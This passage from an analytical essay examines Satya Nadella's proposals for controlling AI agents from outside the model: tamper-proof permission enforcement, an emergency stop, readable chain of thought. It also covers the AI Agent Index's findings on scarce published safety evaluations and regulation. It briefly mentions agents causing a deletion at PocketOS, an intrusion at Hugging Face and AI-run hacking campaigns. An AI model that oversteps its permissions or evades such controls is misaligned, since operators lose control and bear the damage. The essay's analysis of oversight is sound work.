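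Nadella notes that engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way they can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular lines of code. A developer's assurances therefore don't relieve a company of responsibility for what its agents do. He wants the controls to sit outside the model, and cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights another of his demands, that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

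This is sound advice for an operator, and the deletion at PocketOS supports it. But it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own documentation, because customers wouldn't need to assume that the model is compromised if a standard ensured safety by design.

The comparison with insiders is incomplete. Companies restrict powerful employees, but they also check references and try to hire honest people, because a dishonest finance director can do a lot of damage within the limits of the job. The equivalent for a model is alignment training and checking its safety results before buying it. Nadella's examples of good practice begin after the insider has been given access, and he says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment" to start with engineering.

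Yet he can't set it aside completely. He calls it non-negotiable that companies can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, though he concedes that this reasoning isn't dependable. No operator can supply a readable chain of thought, because that depends on how the developer trains the model.

Another difference from employees is that thousands of companies may run the same model, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once. Nadella's answer is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. Using several models would help if they fail in different ways. It would also suit Microsoft, which hosts models from many developers and sells identity and governance software that runs outside them.

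### What operators don't learn about their agents

Nadella wants companies to judge for themselves what a model may do, but agent makers often don't publish the information companies need for this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using public material and correspondence with the makers. It lists a published safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), Staufer observes that newer agents work for longer without people, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems".

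The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 23% had responded by publication, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some companies may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private. That would be better for the public than no testing, but customers can't compare agents using results they don't have.

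The Index also rates autonomy on a five-level scale, with the user doing less at higher levels. Agents built with enterprise products are at levels 1 to 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. The employee who builds such an agent may therefore form an impression of it while supervising it closely, then leave it to work under much looser supervision. How the agent behaved during design is limited evidence of how it will behave once it is running.

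The Index covers agents available by December 2025, and some developers have published a great deal since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes the tests of prompt injection and confirmation policies described earlier. But a system card mainly describes a model. Customers often buy an agent that another company has built around the model with different instructions and tools, and the test results may not apply to that agent.

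Even a detailed card leaves out much of what an operator needs to write rules. The shop would want to know which kinds of error remain after training, because its rules should target those. It would also want test results with the developer's classifiers both on and off, in case its own version runs without them, and a warning when an update changes how the model responds to a refusal. Without this information, a company has to discover the model's weaknesses on its own systems.

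### Whether money and effort have moved

There is little evidence that runtime governance is drawing effort away from alignment. Nadella's essay is the clearest sign of a change in priorities, but it advises companies that use models, few of which could do alignment research, and it gives no budget or staffing figures. Microsoft's draft code, published weeks earlier, suggests the opposite.

Spending on security companies is easier to count, but it is harder to interpret. Google paid an enormous sum for Wiz, as did Palo Alto Networks for CyberArk. However, both acquired companies built their businesses on protecting clouds and accounts in general, and Palo Alto Networks was unlikely to spend the money on alignment research instead. Effort has shifted only if someone who would have paid for alignment now pays for controls. AI developers pay for both, so outsiders could best check for a shift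 if developers published the staff and computing time they give to each every year. Neither the statements to customers nor the draft code described here includes such figures, so these documents can't show whether hiring has shifted either.

The evidence from regulation is mixed, and none of it shows a government replacing demands for safer models with demands for better controls. The 2026 guidance on agents concentrates on identity, permissions and containment, but much of it comes from cyber agencies, which have always worked on those subjects. The EU postponed the duties on builders and operators of high-risk systems together, and kept its separate duties on model developers.

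Incidents have also prompted work on training. Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for its draft code. OpenAI planned changes to its training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and the ROME researchers wrote new training examples. These are only a few cases, and most of the changes were still plans when the companies announced them.

The OpenAI and ROME incidents also began on the developers' own systems, where the developers had full logs and an obvious reason to act. In the PocketOS case, where the damage happened at an operator, the repairs on record were to the storage service. A developer can learn from an operator's incident only if it gets the details. Nadella proposes that companies share what went wrong and which controls failed. From December 2027, Article 26 will require operators of high-risk systems in the EU to report serious incidents to the provider.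 A model's developer would learn most from harm that got past the operator's rules, but operators often don't notice that kind of harm.
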